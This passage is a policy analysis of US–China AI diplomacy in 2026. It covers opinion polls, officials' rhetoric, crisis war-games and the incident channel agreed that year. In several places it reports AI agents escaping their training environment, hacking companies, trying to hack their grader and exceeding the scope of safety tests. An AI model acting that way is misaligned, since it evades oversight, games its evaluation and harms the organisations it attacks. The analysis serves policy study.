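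A less worried Chinese public would be an obstacle to joint restraint, but leaders and experts may differ from the public. Craig Mundie's impression from talks between experts was that the Chinese side worried more. Chinese decision-makers could therefore be more worried than their foreign counterparts even if the Chinese public is less worried than the public elsewhere.

### The same questions in both countries

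American polls are hard to compare with Chinese ones because their wording, dates and samples differ. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) avoided most of these problems. In January 2026, Ipsos put the study's questions to 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States.

People in the survey rated six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. They also rated AI's general benefits and risks, including unemployment, voter manipulation, loss of control over people's lives and threats to humanity's existence.

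Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what they had predicted. They suggest that some people may see military AI as a strategic necessity in a dangerous world. The finding counts against the common-enemy hypothesis because it shows that fear of AI and support for an arms race can go together.

This result is a correlation across all nine countries, so it cannot show that fear causes support, or that the pattern is equally strong in China and the United States. Some people also give high ratings to almost everything, which could explain part of the link. Perceived benefits predicted support much better than perceived risks did.

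It also seems to contradict the 2018 experiment, in which a warning reduced support for military AI. But the Musk article blamed the arms race for the danger, while Jungherr and colleagues asked about the risks of AI in general. People who think the race is the danger have a reason to want less military AI, whereas those who think AI is dangerous whoever builds it may want their own army to have it too. Campaigners who hope fear will produce restraint might therefore do better to warn about the arms race than about AI in general.

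The two publics agree on the least popular use, which in all nine countries was the system that kills without human intervention. An agreement to keep humans in control of lethal weapons would therefore start with some public sympathy on both sides, but it would do little to slow the race to superintelligence.

### From opinion to policy

Ordinary citizens don't negotiate treaties, and few surveys cover the people who do. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that relatively few studies cover political elites. It identifies only one earlier survey of American policymakers, which covered 690 local officials and topics such as self-driving cars. City and county officials know little more than anyone else about how the US government would respond to a Chinese offer.

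At a Yale School of Management event in September 2026, 93% of the chief executives polled said that AI safety threats were real. *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites the figure from the Wall Street Journal to argue that no country can deal with the risks alone. But the audience at one event is not a representative sample, and an executive can accept that a threat is real and still want to beat China.

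American policy has not followed public opinion closely so far. Ortutay and Sanders report that most adults think AI is developing too fast, but President Trump has resisted a slowdown, arguing that China would gain. This has hurt him somewhat, since 67% disapprove of his handling of AI. But the Democrats have gained little. According to Labow, 23% trust them more on AI, 21% trust the Republicans more, and 39% trust neither. Opinions about AI don't decide many votes, so politicians have little reason to act on them.

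The link between public opinion and policy is harder to trace in China, because the leadership does not face competitive elections and the government censors public debate. Chinese leaders may still care about public anger, for example over lost jobs. But it would be easier for them than for an American president to agree to restraint without public demand for it, or to refuse it despite that demand.

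### A better test

A proper test would ask people in both countries the same questions at the same time, after translators had checked each version against the other. Researchers would randomly assign each person to read one of four short texts: one about AI that escapes control wherever it is built, one about dangerous AI in the rival country, one about dangerous AI at home, and one on an unrelated subject. If the common-enemy hypothesis is correct, the first text should increase support for joint restraint and reduce hostility to the rival. If the danger hardens rivalry instead, support for racing should rise.

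Everyone would then answer two questions that existing polls leave out: whether their country should slow down if the other does too, with inspectors to check, and whether it should slow down if the other does not. People who say no to both see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, and people who say yes only to the first see an assurance game. People who say yes to both want their country to hold back even if it does so alone. Researchers could then see whether fear moves people from one group to another. They should ask separately about talks, warning lines, safety rules and a slowdown.

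The survey would need about 1,600 people per text, or 6,400 in each country, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between two texts. Researchers should also question the same people again a few weeks later, since the effect of a short text may fade quickly.

Chinese respondents would need protection too. One method is to show half of them four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "China should slow its AI development". If the averages are 2.0 and 2.4, about 40% agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody has said whether they agree with that particular statement. The method needs even larger samples, and the Chinese authorities might not allow such a survey.

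Finally, researchers should ask these questions of people who have worked on security policy for each government. Serving officials would rarely answer candidly, but recently retired ones might, and a few hundred of their answers would be better evidence of what governments would do than thousands from the public.

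## Whether officials place the danger in AI or in the rival's AI

Researchers have rarely managed to question senior officials about AI in private, but officials in both countries often discuss it in public. Many describe AI as dangerous, at least in the other side's hands. They often mean different dangers, and only some of these give the two governments a reason to hold back together.

### Four dangers under one name

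People use the phrase "AI risk" for at least four things:

| Danger | Example | Policy it suggests | Common opponent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI agents spread between networks and nobody can stop them | Joint limits, shared tests, plans for shutting systems down | Yes, the AI |
| The rival's deliberate use | The rival's army deploys swarms of AI-driven drones | Staying ahead, restricting chips, building defences | No |
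| The rival's carelessness | The rival's laboratory releases an AI it can't control | Slowing the rival down or building first, perhaps sharing safety methods | No, though both would suffer |
| Misuse by third parties | Terrorists use AI to design a pathogen | Safeguards on models, shared intelligence | Yes, the terrorists |

An AI escape from a laboratory in Shenzhen that did damage in both China and the United States could be both a loss of control and a result of a rival's carelessness. Before any such escape, an American official who thinks AI could just as easily escape from a laboratory in California has a reason to want limits everywhere. One who thinks only Chinese laboratories are careless will want to slow China down or build first. In the two-state example with unequal fears, a state that thought only its rival was careless had more reason to race the more it feared catastrophe.

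Criminals and terrorists threaten both governments, but they are a common opponent only while neither government shelters them or suspects the other of using them.

A good way to sort statements is therefore to ask whether the speaker admits that the danger could come from home.

### What American officials say

Donald Trump mostly talks about AI as a contest. On 13 September 2026, a day after Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay asking for a slowdown, Trump played down the idea and said that "whoever wins AI, wins" (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). He also argues that regulation could let China overtake America (ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, 2026). Earlier that month he had called fears about AI a hoax (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026), and on 22 September he told the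 United Nations that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control the technology. These remarks suggest that Trump fears losing the contest. That is closest to a fear of the rival's deliberate use of AI, though he didn't explain in them what China would do if it won.

Hours before meeting Xi Jinping on 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Prosecutors can deter people who misuse AI, and perhaps companies that are reckless with it, but they can't do much about a system that nobody controls.

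The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, places the danger in China more explicitly. On 20 November, just after a Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If the Chinese state is behind the attacks, Bessent is describing deliberate use. But many Chinese models are open for anyone to download and run, and if the attackers are criminals, the Chinese government could in principle work with the United States against them. Bessent treated the attacks only as a reason to stay ahead.

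He can separate the two subjects. In the same interview, he said the leaders' agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". But in an earlier post, which Transformer quotes, he had said the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard, a use of "safety" that doesn't refer to AI's behaviour.

Members of Congress have also placed the danger in the rival's AI. At a June 2025 hearing, one of them called the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI "a weapon for authoritarian control" and gave this as a reason for a bill to track the location of advanced chips (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). In written testimony for the same hearing, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) argued that AI from authoritarian countries would be "inescapably intertwined and imbued with authoritarianism", whatever its builders wanted. But Clark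 was unusually clear that there are two dangers, calling winning the race necessary but not sufficient because America would also have to deal with risks in the technology itself.

### What Chinese officials say

Xi's language fits the common-enemy hypothesis much better. In the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the September meeting, which Stan quotes, Xi told Trump that "AI must be kept under human control" and that the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". He didn't say whose AI might escape or who might misuse it. Taken at face value, his words refer to loss of control and misuse by third parties, dangers that rivals share.

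In the same account, he also says that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other". American chip controls are the most obvious way one of them guards against the other, so the appeal to a common danger is also a request for chips. According to the ministry, Trump said that AI "concerns the future of humanity". This sounds little like his own posts, and the White House had not published its account by the next morning. The quotation is better evidence of what the Chinese government wanted people to hear than of what Trump thinks.

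Other Chinese officials have expressed concern about AI itself. ABC News reports that the head of the Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing that the need for cooperation with the United States was growing.

When Chinese ministries talk about America, though, the danger they describe is usually American power. The commerce ministry has accused the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry". That complaint doesn't strictly fit any of the four dangers, because it is about being shut out of AI rather than what AI might do.

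Each government describes AI in a way that suits its position. The United States, which has the better chips, describes a contest, while China describes a common problem and calls for sharing. Xi may well mean what he says, but he gives up nothing by calling for human control, and he might speak differently if China had the lead.

### Amodei's essay and the reply from Beijing

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is a good test case because he tried to deal with several of these dangers at once. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk later endorsed it, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

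In the essay, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI systems are increasingly helping to build their successors, so AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. The second is the attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which also tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He adds that similar, less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic, and says every leading company should act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it. This is a fear of losing control of AI itself, since he admits that the danger could come from his own company.

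His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the kind of access employees have, a step Anthropic has already committed to. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance. Training would continue, but companies would have to take enough time to make each model safe.

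Amodei names other dangers when he writes about China. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world". His first fear is carelessness, because he expects projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party to run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". His second is deliberate use, because if these projects get away with it, they could dominate democracies militarily. The word "carefully" is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay, in which the alarming failures happen at American companies.

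Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Yet he wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China".

Asking for both chip limits and a Chinese slowdown has a logic. Amodei hopes that slowing down will give alignment research "an extra year or two". By Bauschard's account, he also thinks the democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, which Anthropic had put at "at least several months" in May. A lead of several months is too short for a delay of a year or two, so either chip limits have to lengthen the lead or China has to slow down too.

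Chinese officials and state media criticized the essay. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony", and the state newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed out in the same newspaper that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American institute, made a similar point more gently to ABC News. She asked "what exactly does that cooperation look like" if the United States wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its computing power.

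Nobody in these replies denied that AI could escape control, but they disagreed about who would gain from the remedy. This gives the hypothesis some mild support, because two governments can bargain over a remedy more easily than over whether a danger exists. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should use the threat of throttling to get a deal that binds both countries. Salib would use restrictions to bargain, whereas Amodei presents them as a way to stay ahead.

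The wording may itself have made cooperation less likely. In a letter to the same Singapore newspaper, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (The Straits Times, 2026), a freelance policy adviser wrote that China was unlikely to join talks after Amodei had called it a "grave danger". The letter also cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more reluctant to cooperate against common threats. That finding fits the adviser's concern, though the study looked at ordinary people rather than leaders.

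### Why the blame moves to the rival

*A Costly Illusion of Control*, in the Cairo Review, describes how American concern in 2021 and 2022 focused on the misuse of AI in general, then shifted to China as the country that would misuse it. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, traces a similar change among AI companies and their investors. They began by talking about benefits and risks for all of humanity, and by 2024 were warning mainly about an adversary getting powerful AI first.

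Distrust explains part of this. Officials can't see inside a rival's laboratories, so they are likely to judge the work there by what they already believe about the rival. Chinese engineers do the same. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a viral blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher. Liu doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the best AI cheaply to everyone, and he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control it. He expects AI to take over the work he loves, but feels he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Amodei reasons in much the same way about China.

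Some of the suspicion is based on evidence. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Chinese commerce ministry called the charge groundless and said many AI companies use distillation. Even if the charge is true, copying a model is different from attacking someone with it. But officials can point to an incident like this, whereas an AI that permanently escapes control is still hypothetical.

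Domestic politics also makes it safer for American politicians to treat China as the threat than as a partner. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," the policy researcher Samm Sacks told Transformer. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials.

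Technology companies also have a financial reason to warn officials about China. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American innovation would mean falling behind Chinese competitors, and opponents of a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests said it would "let China take the lead on AI". Transformer reports that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a huge secret project to build AGI, and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI's proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times.

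Commercial interest doesn't always favour alarm about China. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, calls export controls misguided and argues that America wins by sharing its technology. A company can also profit from a belief it sincerely holds. Anthropic competes with Chinese open models, as Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University, noted, but it also turns away Chinese customers. Werner thinks Amodei and Altman sincerely believe that AI is a winner-takes-all contest. Werner agrees with them that AI is too powerful to let rivals take the lead, but criticises the rhetoric because it could persuade China to race, or even to seize Taiwan while it still can.

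### The rival's AI as a danger of its own

Blaming China is convenient, but that doesn't make the fear wrong. Anthropic warns that governments will soon be able to use AI to repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale and to change the balance of power between nations. An AI that reliably follows instructions would serve those purposes better than one that doesn't, so solving alignment would, if anything, make this danger worse. An American official who feared only loss of control would overlook this danger.

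Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but wants the threat specified. China would have a serious advantage if it could use AI to attack American infrastructure in ways that American systems could neither detect nor repair, but not if it merely scored slightly higher on a benchmark. Drones need factories, minerals and trained engineers as well as AI, and by available estimates the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China. This is a fair reply to vague claims about who leads, but it is weaker against the worry that a sufficiently advanced AI could quickly make up for shortages elsewhere.

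Chinese officials can make the same case about America. Under Amodei's "entente" plan, authoritarian states would face a superior military unless they became democracies. Bauschard cites a warning from a 2025 report that if the Chinese government thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort. So each government has good reason to fear the other's deliberate use of AI, and whatever one does to protect itself is likely to alarm the other.

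Each government can fear both AI itself and its rival's AI, but the remedies for the two dangers interfere with each other. Chip limits may protect America from Chinese drones while also reducing the goodwill that a joint slowdown would need. Speaking to ABC News, Sacks set the modest goal of having the two leaders admit that AI endangers both their countries, which would make further cooperation politically easier. Officials can make that admission without giving up the chip controls.

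### Blame in simulated crises

Officials tailor their public statements to an audience. Crisis exercises, in which participants must make decisions with too little information, may reveal more about whom the participants suspect.

RAND runs a series of games in which players act as the senior members of America's National Security Council. One player leads the discussion as national security adviser, and the group works out what is happening, considers options from its staff and recommends a response to the president. Girven, who works on the series, counts 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players a session.

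RAND ran its "Robot Insurgency" scenario, which opens with news of a massive cyberattack, four times with different players. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports that the players came to prioritise three capabilities: rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, tougher infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. The United States could build all three alone, and they would be useful whether the attacker was China or an AI with no owner. These priorities therefore don't show whether players suspected China or wanted to ask it for help. The wish for faster analysis does suggest that players felt they knew too little about what they were facing.

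The set-up also limits what such a game can show about cooperation. All the players are on the American side, so they can decide to call Beijing but can't find out how a Chinese team would answer. And governments are used to asking which country is behind a cyberattack, so a scenario that opens with a cyberattack probably makes players suspect a rival.

Another exercise made the rival even harder to ignore. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a scenario that began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory, then added signs of foreign interference. The scenario is realistic, but those signs give players a rival to blame. To learn how readily people blame a rival, the designers would need to repeat the exercise without the interference.

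*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) has the advantage of drawing on real decision-makers. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in an AI crisis. But none of these countries is one of the two main rivals, and their officials may find it easier to imagine asking others for help than officials from those rivals would.

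The Intelligence Rising games come closer to the question because teams play competing governments and AI companies and can negotiate with one another. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues described 43 of these games in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), drawing on the experience of the people who ran them. International agreements were a recurring theme, as were doubts about whether they would hold. So rival teams can seek agreements as well as race. But the facilitators described patterns they had noticed and didn't compare games with and without a shared danger, so it's hard to say how much the danger contributed. The players could also talk to other teams whenever they liked, while real officials in a crisis would have to depend on whatever communication channels their governments had already set up.

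## What the United States and China agreed in 2026

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a warning line, and in November the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, reported an understanding on military AI. These two steps are the closest yet to a real-world test of the common-enemy hypothesis. Over the summer, American and Chinese AI systems had both broken the limits of their tests, so each government had a domestic example of the danger.

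### From Beijing to Shenzhen

When Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, AI safety was among the technology issues facing the summit, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. During the visit, Trump invited Xi Jinping to the White House for 24 September. In *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), CSIS expected this to be one of four meetings between them that year.

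On 20 September the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, for trade talks in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI only in its headline and last sentence. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the talks the two countries' first dialogue on AI, and that Bessent said the Americans had proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. It was the first such dialogue under Trump, but officials from both governments had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI.

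Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last evening, the White House published the results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The two countries had created a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which would meet again by November, and had agreed on a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. A few hours earlier, Kelly and colleagues had written that the countries lacked a formal agreement. The fact sheet made that out of date, although it is not a treaty.

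Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed the dialogue and the channel. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, but Xinhua continued to call it AI.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi favoured at least some minimum guardrails but hadn't discussed what those would be. Bessent described the military agreement the next day. A fourth meeting is due in mid-December at the G20 summit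 in Miami, where AsiaOne expects tariff cuts and the trade truce to be the main unresolved issues.

| Step | What officials say it involves | Kind of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue, from September | Exchanging views on risks and benefits | Talks |
| Exchange of testing methods, which Bessent expects from the dialogue | Explaining how each side tests advanced models before release | Talks |
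| Incident channel, agreed in September | Alerting each other to serious incidents | Warning line |
| Humans in major military decisions, November | Not letting AI launch a major operation by itself | Safety rule, if China confirms it |
| "Minimum guardrails", November | Nothing specific yet | Unclear |

The table has no row for a slowdown because neither government has promised one. According to the Chinese accounts, Xi didn't ask for one either. In his post before the September talks, Trump called leaving AI alone "China's position also". The Chinese accounts don't confirm that, but they don't contradict it on the speed of development.

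### A line without rules

Neither government has said publicly what would count as an incident, what each would have to tell the other, or who will staff the line. The 1963 hotline agreement at least settled how its own line would run.

Without a definition, it is unclear whether the United States would have had to tell China about an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's models broke out of their training environment and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models. The American proposal covers incidents that threaten national security, and officials could have argued that an attack on two companies was a matter for the police. China might have disagreed, since agents that can break into one company's network can probably break into others abroad.

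An honest alert also reveals to a rival what a country's AI can do. In Tan's model of the race, learning that a rival is close to the finish can set off a sprint, so each government has a reason to define incidents narrowly or report them late. This makes the channel more demanding than the old hotline, which didn't require either superpower to reveal a weakness.

Bessent hopes the dialogue will do more than this. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, in a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before their release. That could eventually lead to common safety rules, but either side could learn the other's methods without delaying any of its own models.

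### Humans in military decisions

Bessent gave several versions of the military agreement in one interview. The broadest was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the narrowest was that nobody should launch a major military operation without a human involved. If an officer orders an attack and a swarm of drones then picks its own targets, that breaks the broad version but complies with the narrow one.

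The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting doesn't mention military decisions. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The word "involved" is also vague, since it covers an officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation.

A clearer precedent came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments said so publicly. The 2026 agreement covers far more than nuclear weapons, but so far only the American side has described it.

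Few governments want a machine to start a war without them, so the narrow version probably stops very little and hardly counts as restraint. The broad version would be real restraint, because both armies have reasons to want weapons that react faster than people can, but it would be very hard to verify.

### Moves in the other direction

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new limits cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Looser chip controls had been one of Xi's main requests in September, according to Roytburg.

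The chip limits slow only one side, so they aren't joint restraint. But they don't refute the hypothesis by themselves, because an official who feared a careless Chinese laboratory might well support them. Despite the limits, Xi met Trump and called for coordination on AI safety. Both governments seem able to discuss AI risk while competing hard over chips, which is encouraging for talks but isn't much evidence for or against a slowdown.

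Washington has also tried to keep the talks from expanding. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. A wider agreement would have no obvious forum, since each country distrusts the one the other might accept.

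The clearest restraint that autumn came from companies. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scaled back the company's AI development in September and wrote that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". The agents that had got loose were OpenAI's own, which fits the idea that a failure at home restrains people more than a failure abroad. But Altman may also have wanted to head off regulation, and a company can reverse such a decision at any time.

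Chinese AI also helped an American company's victim defend itself, without any agreement between the two governments. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that when his team tried to use closed American models against the intruders, the models' safeguards blocked the team. They used an open Chinese model instead.

### Whether fear of AI drove the talks

If fear of uncontrolled AI was the main cause, the talks should have begun or changed after the July incidents, officials should have cited those incidents as a reason, and the agreements should deal mainly with AI that escapes control.

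The timing gives this explanation partial support. Dylan Welch's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (German Marshall Fund) lists the OpenAI swarm among other incidents. Anthropic found that its models had compromised three other organisations in July. It later emerged that Google's Gemini and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had exceeded the intended scope of their safety tests. The American proposal for incident alerts followed in September. By then, worries about catastrophe had put AI at the top of the summit agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

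But the two governments had discussed AI risk in Geneva in 2024 and made their nuclear statement later that year. In May, Trump had also set the date of Xi's visit. So the July incidents could explain why the Americans proposed an incident channel, but not why the leaders met or why AI came up at all.

Officials' statements are less helpful in showing whether fear led to the agreement. The AI terms of the fact sheet, the Chinese accounts and the reported parts of Bessent's November speech all refer to risks or incidents in general, without naming OpenAI's swarm or any other case. That is weak evidence against fear as a cause, because diplomats rarely name embarrassing failures in public, and some may have named them in private. Trump's position is stronger evidence, because he called fears about AI a hoax in the same month that his government agreed to the channel. Bessent may have been afraid,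 but it is hard to attribute the deal to fear on the president's part when he denied having any.

There are several other explanations, and they don't exclude one another.

The same officials negotiated over AI and tariffs on the same day. At the September summit, the leaders also extended their trade truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. CSIS had interpreted Xi's approach in May as an attempt to prolong the truce and prevent new tariffs and export controls. An AI dialogue is an easy way to keep a useful relationship going. Trade therefore explains the timing of the dialogue well, but not why the two sides chose a communication line for AI incidents over some other friendly gesture.

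**Summit diplomacy.** Leaders who meet four times in a year need something to announce. In an interview for *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen, a partner at the Washington consultancy The Asia Group, says both sides may want to "pick something relatively easy" and build trust from there. Chen was talking about farm trade and counted AI among the harder subjects, but within AI, a dialogue and a phone line are the easy things to agree on.

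Bessent has warned about people using Chinese models for cyberattacks, and the American proposal was about national security. Fear of hackers is hard to separate from fear of rogue AI, because the July incidents were hacks too. The rules for the channel would help to tell them apart, since guarding against AI that escapes control requires each side to report its own failures, while for hackers it may be enough for each to ask the other about attacks.

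**Accidental war.** The two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Bessent said the AI dialogue was meant partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and the agreement on military decisions fits this aim better than any other. An accidental war would be a shared danger, but as in the Cold War, the two countries would have no common enemy.

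Most likely, trade and the summit calendar brought the officials together, and the summer's incidents helped get a warning line onto the agenda. Trump and Xi would probably have met and said something about AI even without the incidents, but they might not have met at all without the trade truce. If so, fear of AI partly explains the warning line, but there is no joint slowdown.

Trump's views shifted only slightly, from leaving AI "exactly where it is" in September to setting minimum guardrails in November. Republicans lost the midterm elections between those dates, and polls had shown widespread public worry about AI. He might therefore have been responding to voters' fear rather than his own. But on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, he also said he wouldn't allow strong regulation to hold the technology back.

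### What analysts expected

Few analysts in either country expected a slowdown. Before the Washington summit, Campbell (2026) wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement was unlikely but that there was an opening to cooperate on the most dangerous risks. Welch also expected little, but wanted the leaders to start building channels they would need once the dangers became harder to ignore.

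Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". She is describing what game theorists would call a large winner's advantage, and November's chip limits support her view.

Chinese analysts sounded more hopeful. After the May summit, Fudan University called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the September agreements as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", with officials and soldiers dealing with each other regularly rather than only through their leaders.

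Wang and Kreps could both be right, because Wang addresses how long cooperation lasts and Kreps addresses how much it requires of each side. Wang's view will face a harder test if another dispute like the one over Taiwan in 2022 leads China to suspend talks.

### What would count in 2027

Almost anything that happens in 2027 could look like support for the hypothesis afterwards, so it is worth fixing the tests now. These would count in its favour:

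- A government uses the channel to report a failure of its own AI before outsiders discover it.
- Both governments publish the same definition of an incident, and it includes AI that escapes control in the country making the report.
- Both make their developers hold back systems that fail a safety test, and a leading developer in each country loses months as a result.
- After a serious incident, the two governments agree on a limit to development and a way to check it.

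The last two would be restraint, and the last would be by far the strongest evidence. These would count against the hypothesis:

- A serious incident frightens both governments, and each responds by blaming the other or building faster.
- One government learns from the news about an incident that the other knew of and should have reported.
- One government suspends the AI dialogue to punish the other over chips or Taiwan.

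More meetings, more statements about human control and a successful trial of the line would be very weak evidence that a shared danger leads to restraint, because all of them are likely even if neither government fears AI much. A year without a serious incident would also settle little. If Trump keeps calling the danger a hoax, a lack of restraint would mostly show that he doesn't see the danger, rather than that he sees it and is racing anyway. In that case, the recommendations of officials who do accept the danger would be better evidence.

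The trade truce could show earlier whether the AI dialogue depends on trade. The truce expires on 10 January unless Trump and Xi extend it, perhaps in Miami. If it lapses and the dialogue continues, something other than trade is sustaining the dialogue. If both collapse in the same week, AI was probably a bargaining chip. If the leaders extend the truce, it will remain unclear whether the dialogue depends on trade.
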